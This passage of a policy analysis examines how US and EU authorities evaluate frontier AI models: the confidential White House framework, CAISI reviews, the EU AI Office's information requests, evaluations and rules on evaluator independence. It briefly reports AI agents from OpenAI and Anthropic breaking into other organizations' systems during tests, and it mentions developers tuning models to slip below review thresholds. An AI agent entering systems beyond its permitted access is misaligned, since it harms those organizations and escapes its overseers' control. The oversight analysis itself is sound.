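Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. That seems right, given the export controls on Anthropic's models. A company may be free to refuse a review and still expect trouble for refusing.

The administration finished the framework by August 1 and has kept it confidential. According to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios reporting, the framework was expected to cover many terms that developers and evaluators otherwise settle in private, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders who might leak a model, intellectual property and non-disclosure agreements. It was also expected to specify which "trusted partners" outside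 the government get early access to a model.

There are reasons to keep part of this secret. If developers knew the exact threshold, they might adjust a model to fall just below it, and the test questions would lose their value. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on comments, confidentiality or publication. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

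CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that, as of September 10, the White House had still not released the framework or said when it would. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. But Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

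### Is a developer outside the program at a disadvantage?

No published rule requires developers to undergo CAISI testing before selling to federal agencies, and taking part does not guarantee that agencies will use their products. Anthropic had one of the first two testing agreements but lost its place on USAi in February 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products.

A developer in the program learns how government specialists test a model and what worries them. It also gets free reports on flaws, which it can fix before launch. If GSA's checklists later draw on the same methods, the developer will already know what a good result requires. Under US procurement law, this could amount to unequal access to information, although nobody would have intended it.

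OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent comments on a draft of the August framework, according to Axios. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that firms including these three had not seen the details before a White House briefing. Both accounts may be true if the draft changed. Semafor also pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to join a review whose terms they didn't know. The administration says it is working with many more companies than the best-known three.

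Early access for trusted partners could affect sales more than the review itself. A security company that gets a powerful new model a month before its competitors could find and repair more flaws for its government customers. If officials choose the partners in private, a company they pass over may never learn that there was a list.

For a small developer that sells a billing assistant, the disadvantage is probably slight. Its product is far below the threshold for a covered model, and an agency can test it with the agency's own questions. The disadvantage would grow if contracting officers began to treat a CAISI evaluation as a seal of approval. They might well do so, since it is an easy way to justify a choice, and CAISI does not have the money to test every developer that would then ask. GSA could prevent much of this by publishing its guidelines and checklists in full and telling agencies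 not to give credit for a test that other bidders had no chance to take.

### Commitments to outside evaluators

In September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". His administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

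OpenAI has since brought in "somewhat embedded evaluators", as the newsletter writer Zvi calls them in *AI #195*. Evaluators inside a company can watch a model during training, which a government tester with a few weeks before release can't do. But the company can limit what they see and end the arrangement, as the Associated Press points out. They therefore depend on its consent at least as much as CAISI does.

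The new commitments have made CAISI's job less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government evaluator can test a model against classified knowledge of how an enemy might attack a water system, which private firms usually can't use. It can also compare models from competing companies that would never show them to each other.

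The Trump administration went one step beyond voluntary measures on October 9, when its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If the task force shares these reports, CAISI would learn about failures that its tests had missed.

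## The European AI Office and its dialogue with developers before an evaluation

CAISI and UK AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has had stronger powers under the EU AI Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, and require access to the models. Before doing either, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer.

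### From documents to an evaluation

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model could help a criminal break into a water company's control systems. The Act gives it four ways to find out:

1. Documentation. The developer must already hold technical documents on how it trained and tested the model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks.
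2. Structured dialogue. The office may ask about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before it makes a formal demand.
3. Information request. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents and anything else it needs to check whether the developer complies with the Act. The Act calls this a request for information, but unlike the RFIs that buyers publish, it binds the company that receives it.
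4. Evaluation. Article 92 lets the office, or experts the Commission appoints, test the model.

The office can skip some of these steps. The dialogue is optional, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two separate grounds for an evaluation. The office can evaluate a model if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It could therefore test the model on simulated water systems before it has finished asking written questions. It would have to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, but it wouldn't need the developer's agreement.

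*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the European Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission sets the deadline and can specify how fast the model must run, so that a slow connection doesn't spoil the test. It can also make the developer switch off logging to keep the test confidential. CAISI has to negotiate all of these points. If the model stays on the developer's servers, though, the Commission will need a way to check that logging is off.

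### What the dialogue offers each side

The dialogue before an evaluation is meant to help the office learn more about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. In the water company case, the developer might explain that it ran 300 simulated attacks on an earlier version of the model and none on the final one. The office would then know which records to demand and which version to test. The developer might also persuade the office that it doesn't need the model's weights to answer its question.

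A developer that cooperates may face a narrower demand and may also be able to settle the matter. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it, but the office may hold another structured dialogue first. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can make commitments offered in that dialogue legally binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure. The developer in the example might commit to blocking certain requests about industrial controllers and to paying for a new test in six months.

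Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information than companies that don't. Meta is the best-known developer that has not signed.

If a case follows, however, nothing in Articles 91 to 93 stops the office from using what a developer said in the dialogue. Under the July regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

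### What happens if a developer refuses

The Act sets no fine for declining a structured dialogue, but the office can then send a formal request instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Article 101 applies the same maximum to ignoring a request or denying access to a model, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for these.

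In an urgent case, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. Such an order could be a more immediate worry for a company about to launch a product than a fine several years later.

### How the Commission protects what it receives

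Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. The US has a similar rule that buyers should ask suppliers for only the minimum information during market research, but an evaluator investigating a cyberattack can justify asking for far more than a buyer can.

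Outside experts have the same duties. The Commission must assess whether an expert has adequate security before appointing them, and the expert must maintain it throughout the work. The EU treaties also bind experts to professional secrecy. The July regulation lets the Commission dismiss an expert who does not protect secrets adequately. The check before appointment protects a developer more than the power of dismissal, which would not help much after somebody had copied the developer's weights.

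Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can tell a developer to justify each claim of confidentiality and to supply a version with the secrets removed. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. This does much more to discourage developers from marking too much material as confidential than the procedure the FAR Council proposed in June 2026.

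A company accused of a breach can also defend itself using the Commission's file, which may contain documents from its competitors. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read these in full, but its own employees can't. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such proceedings accepts that these outside advisers may read them, so a developer may prefer to wait for a binding request that specifies exactly what it must hand over.

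### Who counts as independent

The scientific panel created by Article 68 of the Act has 60 members. It can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and its members can evaluate models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) barred applications from anyone employed by, or under contract with, a provider of any AI system or general-purpose model, and it requires members to stay free of such ties throughout their 24-month term. The contract rule presumably covers only paid work and research agreements, since a literal reading would exclude a professor who pays for a chatbot subscription.

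Applicants also had to declare jobs, consulting, advisory posts and research funding from the past five years, including money that went to their institution. These ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission publishes the members' declarations, so outsiders can look for conflicts that officials missed, but a British buyer's conflicts assessment can stay private.

For experts who carry out an evaluation, the July regulation requires the Commission to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A testing firm that worked for a developer 18 months ago might therefore pass, and the Commission only has to "take into account" a more recent contract. In either case, the expert must still meet the Act's general requirement of independence.

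A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert over that objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the problem. This standard stops a developer from delaying a test by challenging one evaluator after another. But objections will reveal only some conflicts of interest, because a developer will complain about an evaluator who works for its main competitor but has no reason to report one who hopes to work for the developer itself. The July regulation requires hired experts to declare their interests, and the Commission should publish those declarations as it does for the panel.

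None of these rules deals well with beliefs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. A scientist who has campaigned for or against advanced AI may have no financial tie to declare. On a panel of 60, such views may balance out, but a single evaluation might involve only two or three experts.

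### The evaluator tender

The AI Office doesn't have enough specialists to do all this testing itself, so in 2025 it invited bids for technical help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value at €9.08 million. Five of the work's six parts cover dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and broader social risks. The sixth is software for testing agents. Under the notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors are to develop tests that only the Commission will hold.

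The notice describes the work but does not list the conflicts of interest that bidders had to declare. The same department's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, for two public chatbots, includes a declaration that the bidder has no conflict of interest and no "professional conflicting interest". The second term covers other work that could harm a contractor's performance, much like impaired objectivity in US law. Bidders for the evaluation work probably had to sign a similar declaration. The Commission would need to know about every recent contract between those bidders and AI developers. If it published the form, readers could see whether it asked about them.

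A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, won the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) part. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. FAR.AI will also be a subcontractor on manipulation. It calls itself independent but does not state in the announcement whether any member of the consortium has recently worked for a developer.

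The number of capable evaluators with no ties to developers appears to be small, though nobody seems to have counted them. SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI for similar evaluations (SecureBio, 2026), so the EU and the US government rely on the same organization. Christoph says few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models. In June 2026, less than two months before its powers took effect, the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and qualified it should expect the evaluators that developers hire to be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

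The EU's code may make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who sign it must have outside evaluators test their models if they can find qualified ones. Each evaluator that accepts such a job then has a recent contract with a developer, which the Commission must consider before hiring it. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that no organization should both provide services to developers and later audit them. With so few specialists, a strict ban could leave the Commission without anyone able to test models for biological weapons risks. The Commission could instead bar evaluators only from judging companies they have recently worked for, and train more of its own staff.

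Developers may also have influenced the standards for these tests. Euronews (2025) reported that in June 2025 two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies hired to help draft the code had conflicts of interest. The groups also said that large American companies had privileged access to the drafting, but the Commission said everyone had an equal opportunity to take part.

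### The first four months

The Commission's experience before August shows why it wanted these powers. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model in May, but Anthropic had not given it access to Claude Mythos after four or five meetings about the model. A spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access.

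On August 29, the AI Office sent its first binding information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published full summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. The Commission did not name the recipients. Staying out of voluntary talks seems to have made a formal demand more likely, at least for the second set.

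The office then turned to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found that the documents the two companies had released voluntarily were insufficient. On November 6, the office sent both companies further questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed.

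Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research and development before a model goes on sale. But KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* points out that developers of the riskiest models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. If the exemption is broad, the office may have to wait until a model is released before it can compel the developer to discuss a dangerous test.

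OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by November 24. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, perhaps starting that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far sent them only information requests, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission has not disclosed any structured dialogue with a developer or any Article 92 evaluation. It says it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but this informal contact is not the structured dialogue described in the Act. It also says it is building secure facilities to test models itself.

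### Do compulsory powers make developers more candid?

A developer has less to gain from withholding a document during talks if it knows the office can demand it. The office can also ask awkward questions without fearing, as a voluntary evaluator might, that it will lose access to the next model. Early results give this argument some support. Every company that received the August questions on safety replied, whereas the meetings about Mythos months earlier had ended without access.

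A developer's reply can be complete enough to avoid a fine and still omit important information, and a penalty can't make a developer disclose something it hasn't noticed. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

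The office's powers also give developers a reason to be guarded. Suppose an engineer tells the office during a dialogue that the company never tested its model on industrial controllers. The office needs to know this, but the admission could also be evidence that the company failed to assess a risk. A cautious lawyer would keep the engineer out of the meeting and send a carefully worded document instead. In a voluntary test by UK AISI, the same admission would probably lead to an extra test and no fine.

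Compulsory powers therefore seem better at getting developers to hand over records than at getting them to share their doubts. The office can get records without a dialogue. To encourage developers to share doubts, it could promise not to seek a fine over a gap in testing that a developer reveals in a dialogue and fixes by an agreed date. The promise shouldn't cover false statements or serious incidents, which developers have to report anyway. The office could also publish how many dialogues it holds and how many end in commitments, without naming the companies. Otherwise, other developers will have to judge how risky it is to be candid mainly from what happens to OpenAI and Anthropic.
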